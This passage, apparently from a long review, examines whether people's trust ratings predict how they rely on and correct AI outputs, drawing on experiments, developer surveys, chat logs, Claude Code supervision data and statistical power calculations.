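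Other experiments suggest that trust ratings predict the kind of mistake people make better than they predict how good their judgement is. In Hunsicker and colleagues' study, people who trusted the algorithm more stayed closer to its wrong scores. In Beck and colleagues' study, people who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

### Beliefs that lag behind performance

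Even if reliance followed beliefs perfectly, it would be appropriate only if the beliefs were accurate. Biswas and colleagues tested how quickly people's estimates of the AI's accuracy changed with experience, by comparing them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Their version treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier answers that she had already seen. After answer number *t*, her belief should change by

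$$\Delta b_t = \frac{o_t - b_{t-1}}{n_0 + t}$$

Here $o_t$ is 1 if the AI's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, $b_{t-1}$ is the belief the rule prescribed before that answer, and $n_0$ is the number of imaginary earlier answers. A large $n_0$ means she holds her starting belief firmly, so each new answer changes her belief less.

The researchers worked out $n_0$ by asking people in advance how one right or wrong answer would change their estimate of the AI's accuracy. Suppose someone starts at 60% and says that a right answer would raise her estimate to 68% and a wrong one would lower it to 48%. The rule gives those figures when $n_0$ is 4, meaning that her starting estimate counts as much as four earlier answers. If the AI's first answer is wrong, her estimate should drop by 0.6/5, or 12 percentage points. On average, people moved about 52% as far as the rule prescribed, which would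 take her only to about 54%.

The lag can be large over a whole task. If the AI gets three of the ten grammar items right, this person's belief would fall from 60% to about 39% under the rule. If she moved half as far at each step, she would end at about 49%, well above the AI's true accuracy of 30%. She would then rely on the AI too much even if her reliance matched her belief exactly.

However, the measured lag may be exaggerated. The benchmark depends on people's own predictions of how they would react, and people may overestimate how much a single answer will change their minds. Errors in those predictions would also push the figure below 100%, because noise in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens a regression line. The main analysis could use only 3,430 updates out of 7,200 items, mostly because many predictions were inconsistent or otherwise unusable. Looser rules that kept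 up to 6,560 updates gave similar figures of 47–49%.

Biswas and colleagues conclude that people rely on AI "based on subjective beliefs rather than objective performance". Part of their evidence is a test in which the AI's actual accuracy had no significant effect once they controlled for people's beliefs (p = 0.459). But that test looked at the effect on the estimates people brought to the next task, not on whether they let the AI answer. When the researchers left beliefs out of the model, actual accuracy did predict those estimates, so performance seems to matter through people's beliefs about it.

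The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of the AI's accuracy from the effect of the task. The AI was always worst at grammar and best at pictures, and people let it answer less often in the grammar task. They may have noticed its errors, or they may have been more comfortable checking a sentence than planning a trip.

### What carries over to correction

If people who trust a system more accept more of its outputs, reviewers who trust it more should make fewer corrections, so they should undercorrect more and overcorrect less. The advice experiments give no reason to expect trust ratings to predict whether a reviewer corrects the right outputs.

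The fact-checking experiment most resembles correcting a model, because people saw the output and the explanation before making any judgement, and choosing to do more research is much like flagging an error for someone else to fix. Its finding that trusting people used the evidence less may well apply to reviewers. The effect could even be stronger among reviewers, because checking can take them more effort. People in the experiment could open a document with one click, whereas a radiologist may have to find a patient's earlier films before she can tell whether a prediction is right.

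Self-confidence probably affects how people correct a model, too. A reviewer who doubts the model but doubts herself more may still accept its output, as the students did with the assistant that had always been wrong. This is most likely on hard items, where corrections are most valuable. Asking reviewers how sure they are of their own judgement on each item would take little effort, and their answers might predict acceptance about as well as their answers about the model.

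The effects of a model's track record are less likely to carry over to reviewers, because those effects were clear only when people learned the right answers, which reviewers rarely do. Without that feedback, a reviewer's rating of the model may mostly reflect how often she agreed with it.

It is also unclear whether opinions carry over from one version of a model to the next. In the experiment with three tasks, people's beliefs partly carried over between tasks, although the tasks had little in common. An estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with an estimate about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Pesenti and colleagues found no such effect on ratings or overall agreement after an announced update. People may start afresh when they think a system has changed but not when they think only the task has, though neither experiment tested this.

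Correcting a model can also change how much people trust it, as it did for the weak model in Smith-Renner and colleagues' study. A reviewer's high trust rating may describe the model she hopes to have after retraining, while she relies on the current one. People who only receive advice have no reason to distinguish between the two.

Finally, the answer depends on what people are trusting the system to do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people compared three AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas, then chose which, if any, they would use for new tasks. They turned down all three in 12% of choices when the adviser would only give advice, and in 38% when it would act for them. The choices were hypothetical, and the study did not include a trust scale. But the advisers were the same in both cases, so a single trust rating of each could not have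 predicted both sets of choices. A reviewer might be happy to let a model suggest a label but unwilling to let that label into the training data unchecked, and a general question about trust does not specify which of these she should rate.

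## Interviews and records of real use

Outside experiments, people use AI systems for their own tasks, and the results affect them. Researchers can learn what these people think of a system from interviews and surveys, and what they do with it from usage records. But researchers seldom have both kinds of data for the same person, and they usually don't know which outputs were wrong.

### Students who distrust AI and use it anyway

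Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students thought aloud while comparing pairs of short answers to questions about electrical engineering, such as what a loop current is. Each pair had one answer from a person and one from a language model, and some of each were wrong. The researchers showed the answers without labels in the first round. In the next two, they labelled each answer with its source, correctly in one round and with the labels swapped in the other.

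The paper gives no figures from these comparisons. Its findings come from what the students said about getting help with their studies. They trusted teaching assistants, who had taught the material before and knew where students struggle, but rarely asked them for help. They were afraid of being judged or looking incompetent, and one said, "I don't want to bother them". They thought AI made things up and was bad at mathematics, but it was always available and nobody could see them using it. One student said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option", and another admitted to using it "way more than I probably should".

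Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on how competent a source seems, while reliance depends on how easy and comfortable it is to use, so the two may operate independently. The interviews show only that a student may turn to a source she trusts less if asking the one she trusts more would embarrass her. They don't show that trust makes no difference once she has the AI's answer, and students who trust AI more may well copy more of it. "Reliance" here means going to a source for help, whereas in most of the experiments it means accepting an answer.

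The study relied on eight volunteers describing their own habits, so it can't show how common this pattern is. But it identifies a cause that the advice experiments were unlikely to find, because their participants received advice without having to ask anyone for it. A junior radiologist might similarly accept a prediction she doubts because the alternative is to wake a senior colleague.

### Surveys of software developers

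Developers also report using AI tools while distrusting them. The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow surveys developers every year, and its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025. Over the same year, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Three in four said they would ask another person when they didn't trust an AI's answer, so the students' reluctance to ask may have a lot to do with being students.

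Trust and use may still be linked among individuals even when their totals move in opposite directions. For example, employers may have pushed everyone towards AI while the developers who trusted it most remained its heaviest users. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 62% of all respondents had a favourable view of AI tools, compared with 71% of daily users. This difference hints at such a link, although a favourable view is only related to trust, not the same as it.

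Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) also reports how much 14,304 people said they trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their work.

| Trust in AI output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
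| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the first four rows, reports that 87% had some level of trust, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The two figures aren't comparable because the earlier one counted people who trusted the output's accuracy, while the new one includes people who trust only what they can easily check. Lee and See define trust as involving uncertainty and vulnerability, and someone who has verified an answer has little of either. Counting only the people who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%.

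The most popular answer describes a sensible policy for correcting a model, but it doesn't show whether these developers actually check, or whether they notice the errors when they do. The uses they reported fit the policy. Writing code in familiar areas was the most common, at 67%, while only 20% used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems.

Use is also a rough measure of reliance, since a developer who rewrites everything the AI produces still counts as a daily user. Our World in Data points out that anyone can take the survey, so the respondents are not a random sample of developers. But Stack Overflow publishes each respondent's answers, so a researcher could test whether the people who trust AI more also use it for more hours a day.

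### Checks and challenges in real conversations

Conversation logs avoid one weakness of surveys because they record what people did. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* uses 489,283 pairs, each made up of an AI answer and the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations. The conversations came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had made public, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share.

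A language model then labelled each reply as checking, challenging or accepting. A reply counted as checking if the person asked for a source, a reason or confirmation (such as "Are you sure?") without offering a different answer. It counted as challenging if the person said the answer was wrong or proposed a correction, whether or not they were right. Replies that did both counted as challenging, and replies that carried on without doing either counted as accepting. The researchers set aside about a quarter of the pairs, mostly because the answer contained no checkable claim or the reply didn't engage with it.

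Of the remaining 368,644 replies, 28.7% were checks or challenges. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. People may be more likely to publish a conversation in which the AI made a striking mistake, which would raise ShareChat's rate. The model's labels are reasonably good. In a sample, a human reviewer who didn't know the labels agreed with 89% of the checks, 92% of the challenges and 81% of the acceptances. But there was only one reviewer, and the sample can't show how many checks and challenges the model missed.

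The researchers compared replies to answers with and without certain features, adjusting for topic, answer length, AI model and the point in the conversation. In the table, a value of 2 means that answers with the feature received twice as many checks (or challenges) per acceptance as answers without it.

| Feature of the AI's answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
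| Suggests verifying the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Includes a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refuses part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Comes with a record of the model's reasoning | 1.21 (could be chance) | 1.28 |

People objected most after refusals, but many of them were probably complaining that the AI wouldn't help rather than correcting a mistake. Overall, people checked answers only slightly more when the AI expressed uncertainty, though designers often hope that doing so will prompt checking. The difference was larger in conversations about technical problems, where people also challenged uncertain answers less often than confident ones.

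The record of the model's reasoning is the closest thing in these logs to a local explanation. Answers with such a record drew more challenges in ShareChat (1.50) but fewer in WildChat (0.86). The two collections differ in their models, their users and what they preserve, and people may choose reasoning models for harder problems, so we can't tell from the logs whether seeing the reasoning makes people more critical.

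All these features together predict very little. A statistical model using only the features of the answer scored an AUC of 0.551 on new conversations, barely better than guessing. A model using the topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation scored 0.592.

Some conversations contained far more objections than others. Among those with at least five usable exchanges, the most critical tenth had checks or challenges in more than 70% of replies. People challenged the AI in 34.6% of replies that came right after a challenge, but in only 10.1% of those right after an acceptance. This gap mostly reflects differences between conversations, rather than one bad answer making people suspicious of the next, because about three-quarters of it remained when the researchers shuffled the order of replies within each conversation. The rest is about six percentage points, and some of it must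 come from people repeating an objection that the AI had failed to address. This fits the face experiments, where early errors had only a small effect on how people treated later outputs.

### Why silence is not trust

Suppose someone asks an AI for a spreadsheet formula, and her next message asks how to make a chart. The log records an acceptance, but she may have done any of several things with the formula. She may have trusted it and pasted it in without checking, or tested it on a few rows first. She may have found an error and fixed it herself because that was quicker than explaining it. Or she may think the AI is hopeless with formulas and have given up on that part.

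The researchers could label an answer only if the user replied to it, so the last answer in a conversation is usually missing from the data. That may be the answer the user finally used, or the one that made them stop trying.

The logs don't show which answers were wrong, so even a perfect record of people's objections would not show whether they objected to those answers. People who object equally often can differ widely in how many errors they catch, as Reviewers A and B did when each accepted 80 of 100 outputs.

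The conversations also suggest why many people don't check. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The software that detects such appeals makes mistakes, and the researchers estimate that the true ratio of answers with an appeal to answers with a web address is between 10 and 20 to one. Most people in these conversations would have had to find a source themselves, whereas people in the fact-checking experiment could open the source documents with a click.

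### How people supervise a coding agent

Agents leave a more detailed record, because people can approve, reject or interrupt what they do. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a person's computer. Its default settings used to require approval for each action, but people could switch this off. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who had used the program 750 times did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

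Anthropic attributes the fall in manual approval to "a steady accumulation of trust", but nobody asked the users about their trust. Interruptions rise with experience, which could just as well be read as a decline in trust. Anthropic's other explanation, that people change how they supervise, is better. People who no longer approve every step can't reject a bad one beforehand, so they have to interrupt the agent instead. The figures also compare newcomers with people who stayed for hundreds of sessions, by which time those who disliked the agent had probably left.

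People also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching errors, so the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors they catch. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, people had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, but the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have been right to step in less often.

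Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed. No single rating of trust in Claude Code could predict both numbers. The difference makes sense because plans come up less often and determine much more of the result. But a rejected plan wasn't necessarily bad, since users can also reject a plan to add a requirement. People made good plans worse in the controlled study of plan editing, and Anthropic's figures can't show whether its users did better.

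The 97% approval rate alone is equally ambiguous. It could reflect good judgement, if nearly all the requests were harmless, or "approval fatigue", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic used an experiment because it needed cases where it knew the right answer. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, so undercorrection was 86%, compared with about a third in Beck and colleagues' emissions study. But more than half of the scored figures in that study were wrong, while these testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Most experiments on correction include far more errors than a good system makes, so they may overestimate how many errors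 people catch in real work.

Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, though each tester saw only one such command, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve them from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment where little could go wrong for them. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most approval requests in its product with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. That is a reason for some caution about the comparison, but it hardly explains why so few testers refused.

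### Expertise and successful sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether people supervised the agent well. A language model read about 400,000 sessions and rated how much each person seemed to know about the task. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. This matches the approval figures, in which people pushed back on plans and let individual actions through.

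People who seemed to know more handed over more work to the agent. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and each from an expert led to about 12. Sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time for novices and 28–33% of the time for people rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else. The comparisons of results adjust for the type and value of the task.

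This agrees with the experiments in which people who knew the subject gave better corrections. It also suggests that people can rely heavily on a model and still use good judgement, which a count of accepted outputs wouldn't show. But the measures of expertise and success overlap. The model rated expertise partly by whether the person corrected the agent or the agent corrected her, so someone whose session went well may have looked more expert. Anthropic also can't see whether anyone later used the code, so a session that passed its tests counts as a success even if someone later found a serious mistake.

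## What the sample sizes and designs can show

Usage records cover hundreds of thousands of sessions but rarely show which outputs were wrong, so most evidence about correction comes from much smaller experiments. These experiments are also uncommon. According to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI included any evaluation by people.

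### The main studies of correction

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested a model whose reasons people can change. It detects a few named features, such as a striped chest on a bird, and predicts from those features alone. If a person switches a feature on or off, the prediction updates at once. People sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate in one study, and photographs of two sparrow species in the other. Some worked alone, some saw only the model's prediction, some also saw the features, and some could change them.

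People who could change the detected features left most of the wrong ones alone. In emails, they changed 22% of the wrong features and 9% of the correct ones. In photographs, they changed 33% and 5%, respectively. Average trust did not differ significantly between the three kinds of AI support.

The table lists these two studies with the other main experiments on checking or correcting a model. A frozen model is a trained model that does not learn while people use it.

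| Study | Year | People analysed | Average per group | Participants | System | Trust | Reliance | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stumpf and colleagues | 2007 | 13 | 13 (all saw every version) | Students | Real, frozen | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kulesza and colleagues | 2015 | 77 | 39 | People with little programming experience | Real, learning | No | No | Yes |
| Teso and Kersting | 2018 | 17 | 17 (all saw every version) | Students | Simulated | Yes | No | No |
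| Ghai and colleagues | 2020 | 36 | 12 | Online workers | Real, learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan | 2020 | 153 | 26 | Online workers | Simulated | Yes | No | Only to exclude people |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues (two experiments) | 2020 | About 180 each | 30 | Online workers | Real, frozen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Beck and colleagues | 2025 | 2,784 | 348 | Online workers | Simulated | Only attitude to AI in general | Yes | Yes |
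| He and colleagues (plan editing) | 2025 | 248 | 62 | Online workers | Real, frozen | Yes | Only whether people edited | Yes |
| Pesenti and colleagues (two experiments) | 2025 | 359; 354 | 120; 118 | Online workers | Simulated | Yes, mixed with perceived accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Bogani and colleagues (two studies) | 2026 | 363; 342 | 91; 86 | Online workers | Real, frozen | Yes | Yes | Yes, in one group |
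| Goulas and colleagues | 2026 | 1,339 | 335 | Teachers | Simulated | Ratings of the grader | Yes | Yes |
| Honeycutt and colleagues (three experiments) | 2026 | 107; 144; 94 | 27; 48; 31 | Online workers; students in the third | Simulated (faces); real, frozen (text) | Yes | No | Only to exclude people |
| Schröppel | 2026 | 80 | 40 | Online workers | Real, frozen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shahriari and colleagues | 2026 | 136 | 34 | Mostly aged about 20 | Simulated | No | No | Yes |

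### How small a difference an experiment can detect

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment gives a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. Suppose two groups of *n* people rate a model, and we measure the difference between their averages in standard deviations. Chance alone makes that difference vary with a standard error of √(2/*n*). At the usual 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching that, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.8 in total:

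$$\text{smallest reliably detectable difference} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The smallest detectable difference between groups is about 0.8 standard deviations with 25 people per group, 0.5 with 64 and 0.36 with 120. Halving it requires four times as many people.

In a factorial design, researchers vary two or more things independently, so they can use every participant in each comparison. In 2020, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan had six groups of about 25 people, but their main comparison, between participants who repaired boxes and those who did not, had about 76 people on each side.

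| Comparison | People on each side | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan: one group against another | 25 | 0.79 |
| The same experiment: improving against declining accuracy | 51 | 0.55 |
| The same experiment: repairing boxes or not | 76 | 0.45 |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues: one group against another | 30 | 0.72 |
| The same experiment: explanations or none | 89 | 0.42 |
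| Honeycutt and colleagues, faces: repairing boxes or not | 53 | 0.54 |
| The same paper, text: one kind of feedback against another | 48; 31 | 0.57; 0.71 |
| Bogani and colleagues: one kind of AI support against another | About 90 | 0.42 |
| Pesenti and colleagues: one order of errors against another | 120 | 0.36 |
| Beck and colleagues: bonus or none | 1,392 | 0.11 |

An interaction, the difference between two effects, is harder to detect than a main effect. In a two-by-two design, it has to be twice as large to be detected equally reliably with the same number of people. The experiments with about 30 people per group therefore provide little evidence on whether feedback changes trust more when people see explanations, unless the difference is very large.

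### Which null results are informative

Beck and colleagues report the most informative null results. If the bonus or the first three figures had changed people's accuracy by more than two or three percentage points, their experiment would probably have shown it.

The 2026 face experiment could easily have missed the effect it was meant to explain. In the 2020 experiment, repairing boxes lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation. With 107 people, an effect of 0.40 to 0.45 standard deviations would reach significance only about half to two-thirds of the time. The true effect may also be smaller than the 2020 estimate, because small studies tend to reach significance when chance has exaggerated the effect. Each of the two text experiments had even less power. The 2020 experiment also doesn't establish that trust stays the same when a model improves or declines, since it could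 have missed a difference of half a standard deviation.

Pesenti and colleagues planned their sample size using simulation, a method other correction studies could copy. They assumed a true effect, generated many artificial datasets containing it, ran the planned analysis on each and counted how often the result was significant. Unlike the simple formula, a simulation can account for similarities among one person's 40 judgements and among different people's judgements of the same photograph. They found that 330 people would give 82% power to detect a small-to-medium interaction between the order of errors, the correctness of the box and the difficulty of the photograph.

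That calculation covered how people handled the boxes, not how they answered the questionnaire. By the simple formula, a study with 120 people per group could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 points on the seven-point rating scale, but could have missed a difference of 0.25 points.

Some recent studies state in advance what a null result would mean. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) had about 50 people in each of four groups, which gave 80% power to detect a fall in accuracy of 8.6 percentage points with a one-tailed test. It also had 89% power to show that one group was less than 10 points worse than another, the margin set for "not meaningfully worse", if there was no real difference. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) planned for 53 people in each of six groups, enough to detect a medium-sized overall effect, though a comparison of two groups could reliably detect only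 differences of about 0.54 standard deviations or more.

Testing whether trust tracks reliance across people requires a different sample-size calculation, because it means measuring a correlation. An experiment needs about 85 people for 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.3, and about 194 for one of 0.2. Ghai and colleagues measured trust, agreement and the quality of people's labels, but with 36 people they could reliably detect only a correlation above about 0.45. In the email study by Bogani and colleagues, 274 people rated their trust in the model, which is enough to detect a correlation of about 0.17. That study's main analyses compare groups, but its data are public, so another researcher could check whether people who trusted the model more also accepted more of its wrong answers.

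However, adding participants doesn't make up for testing too few outputs. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 participants but scored them on only seven figures, and the one from BlackBerry's report had a large effect on the rate of overcorrection. In the sparrow study, each person saw two wrong predictions drawn from a pool of four photographs, so a different four might have given a different result.

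### Simulated systems and real ones

Honeycutt and colleagues simulated their updates so that everyone saw the same outputs. With real updates, people might prefer a system that takes feedback simply because their feedback improved it. Ghai and colleagues argue for studying live systems, because each label changes what the model does next and people may tire as they go.

Researchers should keep the outputs the same if they want to test whether the act of correcting changes trust, but they need a live system to test whether trust follows the improvement from a person's own corrections.

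A frozen model is a useful compromise because its mistakes are real and everyone can see the same ones. Researchers still usually choose how many mistakes people see. Bogani and colleagues used an email model that was wrong on 7.7% of test emails, but they selected emails so that it was wrong on 20% of those each person saw. Without this selection, many people would have seen no errors in ten emails.

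### Who takes part, and for how long

Small samples are normal in this field. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies averaging 95 participants, and 81 of them had fewer than 100. A study that splits 100 people into two groups can reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or larger. Only 34 of the studies reported how much participants knew about AI.

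Medical studies are smaller still. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study. Twenty-one purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer users, and only six of those listed sample size as a limitation. A study that splits 16 users into two equal groups can reliably detect only differences of at least 1.4 standard deviations. Small interview studies can still reveal problems that nobody thought to measure.

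*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that most studies recruit people who are not experts in the task. It recommends repeating the studies with other groups and testing people's knowledge instead of asking them to rate it. Online workers usually lack the specialist knowledge of professional reviewers, so they miss errors that an expert would catch. But they may also be more careful than a busy employee, because researchers often admit only workers whose past tasks almost always earned approval. The participants in the emissions study had completed a median of 523 earlier tasks. Results from online workers may therefore exaggerate errors caused by ignorance and understate errors caused by carelessness.

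Pay may also matter. The online workers who reviewed textbook passages for Honeycutt and colleagues took 19 minutes on average, while students doing nearly the same task for course credit took 24. The researchers point out that online workers earn more per hour if they finish sooner.

The sessions are also short. Forty photographs at six seconds each take at most four minutes, and people spent about nine minutes on the ten emissions tables. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have been too short for fatigue to show. A questionnaire after four minutes measures something closer to a first impression. A radiologist, by contrast, works with the same model for months, sometimes learns that a patient she sent home was ill, and can change her habits.

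### Dropping inattentive people

Researchers often exclude people who fail attention checks or make too many mistakes. But someone who accepts every output without looking may be careless or may trust the system completely. Excluding such people could remove the overreliance the study was meant to measure. The risk is greatest when the exclusion rule is based on performance on the task itself, as it was in the experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues.

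Exclusions can also make groups less comparable. In the sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues, 196 people failed at least one attention check, and 130 of them were in the group that worked without AI. More than half of that group failed, compared with about one in ten of those who could change features. The researchers suggest that the group without AI was not used to reading text on the screen and overlooked the instructions hidden there. If the people who remained in that group were unusually attentive, the study may have underestimated how much the AI helped.

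Bogani and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the 30 people, out of 86, who could have changed features but never did. The rest were 86% accurate, significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the prediction. However, as the researchers partly acknowledge, this compares only the people who chose to change features in one group with everyone in the other. With the same people excluded, those who could change features were also significantly less likely than people who saw only predictions to agree that the model was better than a novice. Using the controls may have lowered their opinion of the model, or people who already doubted it may have been more likely to use them.

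*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) follows the better practice of keeping everyone who completed the ratings in its prespecified main analysis and excluding those who failed the checks only in separate analyses. This proved useful because one of the checks may have had a mistake in its answer key.

### Trust scales cut to a few statements

Honeycutt and colleagues measured trust with three statements adapted from Madsen and Gregor's 25. If the statements are roughly interchangeable, we can estimate what this costs from the average correlation between them, *r*. The reliability of a scale with *m* statements, meaning the share of the variation in scores that is not noise, is then

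$$\text{reliability} = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Madsen and Gregor's full scale had a reliability of 0.94, which implies *r* is about 0.39. Three statements would then have a reliability of about 0.65, and a single statement, as in the email experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues, about 0.39. Noise makes real differences look smaller, so an experiment needs about 1.4 times as many people with three statements as with the full scale, and about 2.4 times as many with one statement.

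Shortening a scale can also change what it measures. The three statements leave out Madsen and Gregor's section on faith, probably the part closest to reliance. A longer scale can include irrelevant items, such as the one about whether the system works slowly among the eight statements used by Bogani and colleagues. The healthcare review found that most studies used their own questionnaires and almost none reused earlier questions, so trust scores are hard to compare between studies.

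### A design that measures all three

An experiment could measure trust, reliance and correction together without thousands of participants. Suppose researchers train a bird classifier on photographs in which one species usually has a watermark, so the model learns to use the watermark. Each participant reviews 80 new photographs. The model is right for a good reason on 56, right because of the watermark on 12, and wrong on 12.

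All participants can change the predicted species and mark parts of the photograph that the model should ignore. Confirming a prediction takes as many clicks as correcting it. On a random quarter of the photographs, participants name the species before they see the prediction, so researchers can measure reliance as well as agreement. Participants also say how sure they are of their own judgement on each photograph.

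The experiment has four groups of 120 participants, and two of the groups see explanations. Halfway through, one group with explanations and one without get a model that has learned from each participant's own corrections. The other two groups get a later version from a training run recorded in advance. Comparing the two kinds of model would show whether results from a fixed sequence of versions hold for a model that learns from its user.

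People fill in a full trust scale before they start, just before the update and at the end. Separate questions cover the current model and the one they expect after retraining. The researchers also ask for a new rating once people have seen a few outputs from the updated model, and compare it with what people do afterwards, so that this behaviour can't have shaped the rating. The main test is whether people who give high ratings accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. The watermarked photographs separately test whether they notice bad reasons behind right answers.

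With 480 people, the main comparisons could reliably detect a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations. The experiment could also detect a correlation of about 0.13 between trust and behaviour. The researchers would keep inattentive people in the main analysis and invite everyone back a week later for a longer session with fewer errors.

Repeating the experiment with X-rays would be harder because few hospitals can spare hundreds of radiologists. A study of forty radiologists could reliably detect a correlation between trust and correction only if it were above about 0.43. Having each radiologist read more X-rays would measure their habits more precisely, but detecting a weaker correlation would still require radiologists from several hospitals.
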